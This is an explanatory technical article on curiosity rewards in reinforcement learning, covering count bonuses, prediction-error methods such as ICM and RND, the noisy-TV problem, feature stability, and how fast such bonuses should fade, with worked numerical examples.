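# Vanishing and nonstationary curiosity rewards: detachment, derailment and moving targets

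## What a curiosity reward is and why it changes as the agent learns

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes and adds to the reward from its task, to steer itself towards situations that it has rarely met or cannot yet predict. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, when the task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. Because a curiosity reward depends on what the program has already experienced, it shrinks with repetition. This keeps the program moving on, but it also means that the program trains towards a target that keeps changing. The program may lose track of a place worth exploring (detachment) or fail to get back to a place it has already found (derailment).

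### Reinforcement learning in outline

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number. In a video game, the state is everything about the current position in the game, but the agent often gets only the screen image, which is called its observation. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network. Many policies give each action a probability and draw an action at random according to those probabilities.

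Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. For a task that never ends, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Many tasks are divided into episodes, each running from a starting state to a terminal one, such as "game over", after which the agent begins again.

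The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. The agent has to learn this value, and its current guess is called the value estimate. A common method moves the estimate for s towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for s′. The effect of a reward therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, through the estimates for the states that lead to it.

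An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find out that another was better. The simplest fix is to add randomness. In epsilon-greedy exploration, for example, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. Amin and colleagues, following Sebastian Thrun's 1992 classification, call this undirected exploration because the agent uses no knowledge of where it has been. Directed exploration uses that knowledge to pick out neglected states and actions, and curiosity rewards are one way to do this.

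### Sparse and deceptive rewards

Random actions work fairly well when rewards are close by. But if the first reward is 100 actions away, and half of the available actions at each step keep the agent on course, a random run reaches it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In real tasks the agent can make more mistakes and still succeed, but its odds still fall exponentially with distance.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls a reward sparse when the agent must take a precise sequence of many actions, often hundreds, between one reward and the next. A reward is deceptive when following it traps the agent in a suboptimal solution. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a household robot looking for the coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the machine gives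 feedback at every step, but it is deceptive because it can lead the robot into a dead end.

Two Atari games became the standard tests. In one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a maze of rooms (24 on the first level), collecting keys to open doors and getting past deadly obstacles. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. To survive between rewards, the player needs several different skills and must perform long, exact sequences of actions with almost no feedback.

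Rewards in Pitfall are even sparser, with Ecoffet and colleagues counting 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms. The game is also deceptive, because many actions lose the agent a few points while standing still loses none. Until the agent finds its first treasure, all it can learn from the score is to avoid moving around. To do well, it has to keep exploring even while it loses points.

### Computing the bonus

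Curiosity methods leave the game as it is and change what the agent trains on. The task supplies the extrinsic reward e, such as points in the game. The agent computes an intrinsic reward, or bonus, i. According to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the main approach is to train on a weighted sum of the two. With a weight β on the bonus, that is

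r = e + βi

The oldest-looking choice for i is a visit count. If the agent has been in state s a total of n times, it receives

i = 1/√n

The first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 1/2 and the hundredth pays 1/10. Some methods use 1/n, which falls faster.

Counting works when states are few and the agent can tell them apart. It breaks down on screen images, since most exact images turn up at most once and nearly every count would be 1. Marc Bellemare and colleagues answered this in 2016 with the pseudo-count, which they infer from a model that assigns probabilities to observations. Let the model give an observation probability ρ before training on it once more, and ρ′ afterwards. A model that simply kept tallies would have ρ = N/M and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1), where N is the tally for this observation and M the tally for all of them. Solving for N gives

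N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The agent can apply the pseudo-count formula to any model's probabilities and treat the result as a count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example with four possible observations and a predictor that starts each of them with a tally of one. If an observation has come up twice in six steps, its probability is 3/10, and one more sighting would raise it to 4/11. The formula then gives N = 3, the true count plus one, and the bonus is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If a neural network replaces the tallies, an image the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

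A different approach pays for prediction error. The agent trains a forward model, which takes the current state and action and predicts what comes next, and the bonus is the amount by which the model misses. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argue against predicting raw pixels. Leaves moving in a breeze change thousands of pixels in ways that no model will get right, and they have no bearing on anything the agent does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) instead converts each state into a short list of numbers, the features φ(s), and makes its predictions there. It learns the features by training a network to work out, from φ(s) and φ(s′), which action the agent took between the two. Details that neither affect the agent nor respond to it give no help with that puzzle, so the network has no incentive to encode them.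 A forward model F then predicts the next features, and the bonus is

i = (η/2) ‖F(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

where η is a scaling factor and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between prediction and outcome. Other feature spaces are possible, and the choice matters a good deal.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, drops the forecast of the future altogether. It begins with a neural network T whose weights are random and stay fixed. T turns any observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor P, trains to reproduce T's output on the observations that the agent meets. The bonus for arriving at s′ is

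i = ‖P(s′) − T(s′)‖²

P's output is close to T's on familiar observations, because P has trained on them, and tends to be further off on unfamiliar ones. It doesn't matter what P has to predict, as long as it improves only where the agent has been, or near it. If P learned to copy T everywhere, the bonus would vanish even in places the agent had never visited. A perfect copy is possible, since P could take on the same weights as T, but Burda and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient training does not find it.

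### Boredom by design

Prediction error as a reward is much older than these methods. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) joined a controller, which chooses actions, to a world model, which predicts their results. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how the reward changes as the model learns. The controller receives reward whenever the world model's predictions are wrong, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and its predictions improve. The reward drops, the controller gets "bored", and it turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable.

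The bonus is designed to shrink each time the agent repeats an experience, either because n has increased or because F or P has been trained on the previous occurrence. Ecoffet and colleagues call intrinsic reward a consumable resource, because a policy that explores one region uses up the bonus there and has to go elsewhere for more.

A second reason to want the bonus to disappear eventually is that an agent trained on e + βi is technically solving a different problem from the one its designers set. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, places count bonuses, ICM and RND in the class with no formal guarantee that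 the best policy for the combined reward is also the best for the task.

Because a curiosity reward fades as the agent learns, it is nonstationary, meaning that its value for the same state and action changes during training. Extrinsic reward normally doesn't change this way. Aubret and colleagues describe it as a static function that does not depend on the agent's past experience of the environment, so a key in Montezuma's Revenge is worth as many points in the thousandth episode as in the first. A learned bonus also depends on the predictor's weights, which change with every round of training. *VendiRL* (2025) treats this as a problem of missing information, because the agent does not observe the factors that change the reward. If the state included every weight of the predictor, the bonus would be a fixed function. In practice the policy sees only a screen image, and the same image can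 earn a bonus of 0.8 one day and 0.3 a week later. Value estimates based on the earlier bonus are then too high.

### Noise that keeps paying

Some bonuses, by contrast, fail to fade. Schmidhuber had already noticed that in an environment with random elements the controller will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the world model keeps making errors there and the controller is rewarded for those errors. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives the example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise, and the fault is now called the noisy-TV problem.

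The arithmetic is short. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as a learnable part g plus noise ε that has nothing to do with the workings of the environment. If the noise averages out to zero, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

(g − p)² + the variance of ε

As the agent gains experience, the first term falls to zero and the second stays the same. An agent with a remote control can learn to switch such a screen on, which is worse than coming across one by chance. Hou and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

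Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the predictor's improvement instead of its error. Schmidhuber (2005) says in a retrospective, *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, that the original scheme had optimistically assumed that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. A predictor makes no lasting improvement on pure noise, so noise gives no lasting reward, but improvement is harder to measure than error. RND instead has P predict the output of T, which is always the same for the same observation, so the target contains no randomness. But a screen of static still produces images on which P has never trained, and Hou and colleagues list RND among the methods that need a great deal of data before they reliably filter out noise.

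Bonuses based on visit counts can also favour noise over information. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings, and a display that shows random digits and colours according to odds the agent already knows. At the start, the agent must choose between keeping the display on and finding out at once whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark. They prove that, over any long enough finite run, every policy that maximises the total count bonus keeps the display on. Such an agent still notices the alarm if it rings, but until then it cannot be certain whether the alarm is late or will never ring, however long it waits.

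### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new material. The network uses the same weights for old and new tasks, and each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on current data, with nothing to preserve the old behaviour. When the training set is fixed, an engineer can avoid most of this loss by shuffling old and new examples together. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so once its policy stops visiting a region, it gets no new data from there. Many agents keep training on past experience stored in a replay buffer, but the buffer has limited room, and new entries eventually replace old ones.

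A table of visit counts keeps its counts even when the policy forgets what it learned. The policy may forget the way to a distant room while the counts along the route remain high, which leaves the agent with no bonus to encourage it to relearn the way. Ecoffet and colleagues give this as a cause of detachment. If the bonus comes from a predictor network, that network may forget too. Its error on old observations then rises, and a bonus that had faded can come back.

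## Choosing the features in which novelty is measured

A faded bonus can also return because the features it is measured in have changed. In ICM, the bonus is the error of a forward model F in predicting features φ, which the agent learns at the same time as F. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) attribute changes in such a bonus to two sources. F improves with training, as intended, but φ also changes, which can raise or lower the bonus in places the agent has learned nothing about. They try to keep the changes in φ as small as possible.

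### Stable, compact and sufficient

Burda and colleagues want a feature space to be stable, compact and sufficient. In a stable space, the same observation always gives the same features. A compact space has few numbers and little irrelevant detail, which keeps F's task manageable. A sufficient space keeps everything important. If the features leave out the keys in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent gets no bonus for finding one. Burda and colleagues rate four candidates, and none clearly meets all three criteria.

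| Feature space | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Autoencoder features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe |

With pixels, φ is the image itself, so it keeps all the information and stays fixed during training. The drawback is its size, since the agents in the study see a stack of four 84 × 84 grayscale images, or 28,224 numbers, whereas the feature networks output 512.

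Random features come from an image network that, like RND's target T, keeps its random starting weights. This makes the features stable, but because the network is never trained, it is partly luck whether they preserve the important parts of the image.

A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The code has to retain most of what is on the screen, which can include noise, and it keeps changing while the autoencoder trains.

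ICM learns inverse-dynamics features by inferring the agent's actions. Pathak and colleagues want these features to represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Inferring the action only guarantees that they represent what the agent controls. An enemy that walks the same path whichever button the agent presses gives little help in inferring the button, so the features may omit it. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023) that these features can filter out noise unrelated to the agent, but may fail when particular actions produce the noise. If the agent can switch on a screen of static, the static is good evidence of which button it pressed, so the features may keep it.

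### Playing without a score

To compare the candidates, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a Pong game with a curious agent on each side, and two 3-D mazes. They used the game score only to measure the results. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because that signal reveals much of the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent rewarded only with a point for every step it stays alive can score highly. Without the signal, dying returns the agent to the start of the game, which it can already predict well, so it earns little curiosity reward.

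Raw pixels performed badly as features in every environment. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so the full Atari comparison covered only the other two. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the games, and those with random features did so in 70 per cent. The figures are 71 and 67 per cent if we count only games where the agent was ahead for most of training. Compared directly, inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55 per cent of games.

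This margin is thin, at about 26 games out of 48. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in three. Score is also an imperfect measure of exploration. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones, either because they explored badly or because exploring that game doesn't earn points. The Atari results do show that an untrained, frozen network was about as good a basis for curiosity as a trained one. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because the games are visually simpler than people had assumed.

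The difference was clearer in Super Mario Bros. With random features and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of the usual 128, an agent rewarded only by curiosity discovered 11 levels. To test whether the learning carried over, the researchers trained agents on Level 1-1 and then let them continue, still on curiosity alone, on a level they had not seen. On Level 1-2, which has the same daytime colours as 1-1, agents using either random or inverse-dynamics features did better than agents starting from scratch. On Level 1-3, which has a night-time colour scheme, inverse-dynamics features still helped, though less, while random features gave no benefit. A plausible reason is that recognising an action takes the same information by day and by night, whereas a random network responds to a change of colour like any other change in the image. The experiment covered only one game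 and two pairs of levels, and Burda and colleagues call for a wider test.

Neither set of features worked well with noise that the agent could control. When the researchers put a television in one of the mazes and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, agents with either set learned to reach the goal far more slowly.

### A rescaled feature

The harm from moving features is easiest to see when the only thing that moves is their scale. Suppose φ consists of two numbers. In some unfamiliar room F predicts (4, 3) and the outcome is (3, 4). Leaving out the scaling factor η, the bonus is

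1² + 1² = 2

Further training now doubles both features everywhere. Even if F keeps pace and doubles its predictions, it is now comparing (8, 6) with (6, 8), and the bonus is

2² + 2² = 8

The bonus for the room is now four times as large, although the agent has learned nothing about the world and F is just as wrong as before. If training had halved the feature values instead, the bonus would have dropped to 0.5, as though the agent had become familiar with the room.

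The problem is worse when F lags behind. In a familiar room where F correctly predicts (3, 4), the bonus is zero. After the doubling, the correct answer is (6, 8). Until F adjusts, the error is 9 + 16 = 25, more than twelve times the bonus the unfamiliar room used to give.

Inverse-dynamics training does not constrain the scale of φ. If φ doubles, the part of the network that predicts the action can halve its weights on φ and make the same predictions. Pathak and colleagues also train F and φ on a joint objective that includes F's error, and shrinking the features is an easy way to lower that error.

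One remedy is to divide the bonus by a running measure of its spread, which corrects an overall change of scale after a delay. Another is to rescale every feature list to length 1 before comparing. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) does this to both predictions and outcomes, and *CIG* (2026) describes the same step for a bonus built on inverse-dynamics features. In the example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, and scaling them to length 1 gives a bonus of 0.08 both before and after the doubling. But if training doubles only the first feature, the bonus falls from 0.08 to about 0.05, although nothing has been learned. Batch normalisation, which Burda and colleagues used in some experiments, handles this case too because it brings each feature separately to a standard spread. None of these corrections helps if a feature comes to encode something different.

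### Why not train the features first?

The obvious way to get features that are both learned and stable is to train φ in advance and then freeze it. But the training images should represent the whole game, and an agent that has yet to explore can't supply them. Unless the researchers have access to the game's internal state, they can't place the agent in later rooms to collect images. They can let it act at random, but then most of the images come from near the starting point. An encoder trained only on images of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge may not represent the timed lasers in later rooms, and once it is frozen, further training can't correct this.

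An alternative is to use pretrained features. *PreND* (2024) replaces most of RND's random target with a pretrained image network, partly because random networks have trouble registering small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. Its tests cover only two Atari games, Boxing and Riverraid, chosen partly because their objects are large enough to give standard RND a fair chance. Pretrained features also omit whatever the network learned to discard during its original training. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is useful if those omissions suit the new environment, but that it gives the designer no direct control over how different two observations must be to count as new.

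Another option is to freeze the features for a while and then update them. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) keeps everything that defines the bonus frozen for a set window of training, so the bonus is a fixed function of state and action within each window and changes only between windows.

### Features that move slowly

BYOL-Explore, the method of Guo and colleagues, lets the features keep learning but has the agent predict an older version of them. It keeps two copies of the encoder. One trains normally, on predicting what the other will make of future observations. The other supplies the prediction targets, and after every training step its weights move a small part of the way towards those of the first:

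target weights ← α × target weights + (1 − α) × current weights

With α = 0.99, the value that Guo and colleagues use, the target encoder's weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the trained encoder's weights at each step. If the trained encoder stopped changing, they would close half the gap in about 69 steps. At the start, the targets are random features. Learning to predict them pushes the trained encoder to pick up whatever helps to forecast the future. This information then passes into the targets, which makes them more worth predicting.

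Setting α to 1 freezes the targets at their random starting values, so stable targets can be compared directly with learned ones. Guo and colleagues made this comparison on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration and on eight 3-D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach a reward. Frozen targets did much worse on both sets, except on the 3-D task Navigate Cubes, where frozen targets and RND both matched the full method. Guo and colleagues argue that random features encourage an agent to move around, which was all this task needed, while the other 3-D tasks required using objects and tools.

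I would not be safe to put the whole loss down to the bonus, however.

In the standard version of BYOL-Explore, the policy shares its encoder with the prediction model, so freezing the targets also changes what the encoder learns. The policy may have done worse partly because the encoder gave it a poorer representation of the game.

Features that are still being trained can also make a bonus vanish too soon. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) trains an agent built on a model that handles both images and text, and rewards it for the mismatch between its own description of a scene and a visual encoder's representation of the image. A small network translates between the two. It learned to do this long before the encoder had finished adapting, so the bonus faded early, an effect the paper calls "curiosity drain". The paper's remedy is to reset the small network to random weights whenever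 the mismatch has stayed low for long enough, while keeping the encoder. This restores the bonus, but some of it will then be for familiar scenes.

### Random features since 2018

Frozen random features are still competitive, but recent work has shown that it matters which random function one freezes. Jeong and colleagues examine cases in which RND gives a low bonus to observations unlike any the agent has met. In one demonstration they trained the predictor P on points arranged in a ring. The empty middle got a low bonus as well, because P had guessed the target T correctly there without ever training on it. In a simplified model of very wide networks, they break T's output into patterns and find that the error left along each one is proportional to

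(λ / (λₚ + λ))² × q

Here λₚ measures how easily P learns the pattern, q is how much T varies along it, and λ is a constant from the training procedure. With λ = 1, a ten-thousandth of the variation remains as error for a pattern with λₚ = 99, and a quarter remains for one with λₚ = 1. P and T usually have the same architecture, so T tends to vary mostly along patterns that P learns easily, and little error remains to serve as a bonus.

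One alternative to RND's target network T is a set of cosine waves with random frequencies. It is also random and frozen, but the designer can set how quickly its output changes as observations become less alike. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents using it kept improving after agents using standard RND levelled off. In a simulated robot task that involves pushing an object, it was the only method tested to reach 80 per cent success within the training budget. But if the output changes too quickly, two noisy views of the same place produce unrelated outputs, and the agent receives a novelty reward for the noise.

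Some newer results also support learned features. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) learns features from the order of events. Its method, C-TeC, trains two encoders to place a state and action close to the states that later follow them, and rewards the agent for reaching futures that these features predict poorly. Simulated robots using C-TeC visited more distinct states than those using RND or ICM, and one humanoid learned to escape a maze by jumping over the wall. C-TeC also unlocked more achievements than RND or ICM in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game.

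The broadest comparison so far, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), gives a different ranking. It tests 24 bonuses in the same kind of agent, which learns a model of its environment while exploring and then practises a particular task. An agent's gain is the amount by which it outscores one that began the task from scratch, as a percentage of the score that full training on the task achieves. Averaged over nine settings, the gain was 20.1 per cent for RND, 17.7 for plain prediction error in the world model's own features, 12.8 for ICM and 0.8 for C-TeC. ICM's additional inverse-dynamics features therefore brought no advantage over the features the agent already had.

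C-TeC's low figure may be partly due to the conversion. The method normally looks about 100 steps ahead on average, but here it computed its bonus on imagined sequences of only 15 steps. Mohamed and colleagues also counted the states an agent visited, which is different from measuring how well it later learns a task.

RND's good result doesn't clearly support stable features either, because in this experiment its frozen random network, T, received the world model's internal state instead of the screen image. The world model kept learning, so the same screen could produce a different input to T later in training, which would change T's output even though its weights were fixed. Keller and colleagues also caution that the methods differ in too many settings to attribute the gaps to any single design choice.

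Never Give Up, a method from 2020, uses learned and random features together. It measures novelty within the current episode using inverse-dynamics features, and multiplies this by RND's measure of novelty over the agent's lifetime. It did better than RND, with an average gain of 23.8 per cent. In Craftax, after 500,000 steps of practice, it scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

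## Setting how fast the bonus fades

A curiosity bonus that fades too fast leads the agent to stop exploring before it has found much, while one that fades too slowly keeps it exploring when it could be scoring. Never Give Up uses two measures of novelty, one that fades within each episode and one that fades over the whole of training.

### Square roots and reciprocals

When the bonus depends on the visit count n, the designer sets how fast it fades by choosing a formula. The two usual ones, 1/√n and 1/n, both give a bonus of 1 on the first visit, but 1/n then shrinks faster.

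| Visits to the state | 1/√n: latest payment | 1/√n: total so far | 1/n: latest payment | 1/n: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.01 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 199 | 0.0001 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,999 | 0.000001 | 14.4 |

The total bonus from repeatedly visiting a state grows without limit under both rules. But under 1/n, the first 100 visits provide more than half of the total bonus from 10,000 visits, compared with about 9 per cent under 1/√n. An agent using 1/√n therefore has much more reason to keep returning to states it already knows.

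Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, study an agent that estimates the probability of each outcome from experience and plans with those estimates. They prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n by a fixed power of n, there is a task on which the agent may never settle on the best policy. The agent has a more than 15 per cent chance of falling short by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. Their proof uses two slot machines, one that pays at random and one that pays a fixed, known amount slightly below the first one's average.

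Suppose the random machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the fixed machine always pays 0.45 and its bonus has already faded. After 100 plays of the random machine, bad luck has left the agent's estimate of its average at 0.40. A bonus of 1/√n adds 0.1, for a total of 0.50, so the agent keeps playing the random machine and can correct its estimate. A bonus of 1/n adds only 0.01, for a total of 0.41, so the agent switches to the fixed machine. It then gets no more data on the random machine, and neither the estimate nor the bonus changes again. The typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for bad luck.

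A bonus that fades faster has an advantage when time is short. Kolter and Ng also prove that a bonus of β/(1 + n), with a large enough β, soon brings an agent close to the best behaviour possible given its starting beliefs and the limited number of steps it plans ahead. An agent with so few steps gains nothing by testing an option if the answer would come too late to use. Their bound on the number of poor steps grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas standard bounds for more cautious methods grow with the square of that number. However, the bounds are based on different standards of success, so they don't show that the faster-fading bonus learns any given task sooner.

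### What sets the pace for a neural predictor

RND's bonus has no n in it. It depends on how quickly the predictor P learns to match the target T, and on which observations. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, derive a formula for this in the limiting case of infinitely wide networks. Let ε(x) be P's error on observation x, so that the bonus is ε(x)². If P trains on a single observation x₁, its error on any x changes at the rate

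dε(x)/dt = −Θ(x, x₁) × ε(x₁)

where Θ(x, x₁) measures how strongly training on x₁ moves the network's output for x. The formula holds whether or not the agent has ever seen x.

Suppose P's error starts at 1 both in a room that the agent keeps visiting and in an unvisited room next door. Let Θ be 1 for the visited room with itself and 0.8 between the two rooms. By the time training has removed the error in the visited room, the error next door has fallen to 0.2, and the bonus there has dropped from 1 to 0.04 before the agent's first visit. If the error had started at 1 in the visited room and −1 next door, the error next door would have ended at −1.8 and the bonus there would have risen to 3.24. Similar observations tend to start with similar errors, though, so the bonus more often drops.

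The learning rate sets how fast the bonus fades. If each training step removes 0.1 per cent of the error in a room, the bonus there halves about every 350 steps, and doubling the learning rate cuts this to about 175. A bonus that halves at regular intervals eventually falls below both 1/√n and 1/n. In practice P trains on many observations at once and learns some of their features slowly, which slows the decline. Batch size matters too, because a larger batch covers more of the agent's recent experience and gives steadier training steps.

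Zanger and colleagues also show that the error remaining after P has finished training, averaged over random starting weights, is proportional to the variance among many networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. Such networks agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so the bonus measures a lack of data, as it should. This proof also assumes infinite width, which keeps Θ constant. In a real network Θ changes during training, and an agent's predictor never finishes training because new observations keep arriving.

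### Keeping RND's predictor slow

When Burda and colleagues scaled up RND from 32 parallel copies of the game, they had to consider how fast the predictor learned. They expected more copies to help because the policy could adapt more quickly to the temporary bonus. But the extra data might also speed up the predictor's learning, which would make the bonus disappear sooner and cancel some of the gain.

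They therefore kept the predictor's batch at the size it had with 32 copies. The predictor trained on a random quarter of the observations with 128 copies, an eighth with 256, and a thirty-second with 1,024. Each copy supplied 128 steps per round, so the predictor always trained on about 4,096 observations, while the policy's batch grew from 4,096 to 131,072.

Burda and colleagues describe the transitory rewards as stepping stones to nearby novel states. A bonus for entering a room leads the policy to learn the way in, and from there the agent can find the next room. The policy must learn the route before the bonus runs out. A larger policy batch speeds up this learning, while the fixed predictor batch keeps the bonus fading at about the same rate.

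In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with more copies scored higher both after a similar number of updates and at the end of training. The benefit levelled off sooner for policies that see only the latest few frames than for recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step. With 1,024 copies, the recurrent agent averaged 10,070 points at the end of training, and one run averaged 14,415. A recurrent agent with 32 copies, trained for longer, reached an average of 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames. One of its runs visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, scoring 17,500. The 1,024-copy experiment used about ten times as many frames as the 32-copy one but less than a third as many updates.

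These results fit the stepping-stone explanation without testing it directly. Larger batches often help a policy on their own, and Burda and colleagues report no run in which the predictor's batch grew along with the policy's, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the predictor's batch from growing. Scores in this game also vary widely between runs, because a single choice, such as leaving the first room to the left or right, can have a large effect.

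### Dividing by a running standard deviation

A prediction error that would be small at the start of training may be large by the end, and the typical size of errors also differs between games. RND therefore divides each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses. This lets the designer use the same weight β across games.

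Dividing by the running standard deviation also undoes some of the fading. If every raw bonus falls to a hundredth of its early value and the standard deviation does the same, the agent receives as large a bonus as it did at the start. The strength of this effect depends on the period the running estimate covers. If the estimate averages over all of training, the large early values keep the divisor high and the bonus still shrinks. If it covers only recent episodes, the bonus stays roughly the same size throughout training.

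A bonus of constant overall size does little harm as long as its differences between states reflect novelty. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor available. Only the first reflects novelty. RND's design removes the second and third but not the fourth.

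Suppose imperfect training leaves a bonus of 0.01 in one familiar room and 0.03 in another. The difference hardly matters while an unexplored room gives a bonus of 1. Once the whole map is familiar and the divisor has shrunk to 0.01, the two rooms give bonuses of 1 and 3. The agent now has a strong incentive to go to the second room, although it is no newer than the first.

### When the bonus should reach zero

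The bonus should fade to zero when the environment stays the same, the agent can learn how it works, and only the task's reward matters in the end. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies such a bonus. The agent holds a probability distribution over ways the environment might work, and the bonus is its information gain, the amount by which a new observation reduces the uncertainty in that distribution. The paper proves that if the agent's beliefs converge to the truth as data accumulate, the bonus falls to zero and the value of each state converges to its value for the task alone. Noise doesn't sustain the bonus, because once the agent knows the probabilities of a random event, seeing more outcomes teaches it nothing new about the environment.

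Under further assumptions, the paper also gives a rate at which the information gain shrinks:

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

Here n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and action, and α measures how smoothly outcomes vary with the state and action. With d = 4 and α = 2, the rate is n^(−1/4), which falls to 0.1 after 10,000 observations. The bonus takes longer to fade in environments that are harder to learn. This rate is always slower than 1/√n, but the two are only loosely comparable because n here counts all observations, while the visit-count formula counts only visits to one state.

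*Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) does something similar for groups of agents, tying the bonus to a measure of uncertainty about value so that the two decline together. With either method, the bonus has to last long enough for the agent to collect the data it needs. The convergence proof assumes that the beliefs settle on the truth, but the unlucky gambler in the slot-machine example has almost no bonus left while its estimate is still wrong.

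In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, even a bonus that fades as slowly as 1/√n favours the random display over information. The agent receives a reward of 1/√k the kth time it sees each of four possible observations. If it starts by finding out about the alarm, almost every later observation is the same, and that observation yields about 199 in total over 10,000 steps. If it keeps the display on and always presses the same button, it can see one observation about 5,000 times and two others about 2,500 times each, for a total of about 337. This total is higher because the bonus fades separately for each observation, and the display spreads the steps over three of them. The bonus favours the display in every run of 64 steps or more.

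Over an infinite run, this preference disappears because every policy earns an infinite total and an average of zero per step, whether or not it asks. Information gain does better, since it favours asking in a run of any finite length. Viteri and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if an agent starts with a finite list of possible environments and gives each some probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always earns a higher total information gain. These proofs concern policies that maximise the reward exactly, and training may not find them.

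### Starting again every episode

Once the bonus for a place has gone for good, the agent has no incentive to return, even if the place leads somewhere unexplored. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, deal with this by emptying the agent's record of visits at the start of every episode. During the episode, the agent stores the features of each observation in a memory. Apart from a small constant, the bonus for a new observation is

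i = 1/√(sum of its similarities to the nearest stored observations)

An exact match adds 1 to the sum and a very different observation adds almost nothing, so the sum works as a visit count for the current episode. Based on this count alone, a room that the agent has entered in a thousand earlier episodes gives as large a bonus as a new one. The lifetime factor from RND can multiply this bonus by 1 to 5, so a familiar place still gives a bonus, and a new place can give up to five times as much.

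Never Give Up was the first method to score above zero in Pitfall without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. It averaged 8,400 points, compared with −3 for RND. However, a policy trained on a permanent bonus never focuses entirely on the score. Badia and colleagues therefore train a family of policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the bonus, including one with β = 0 that pursues only the score.

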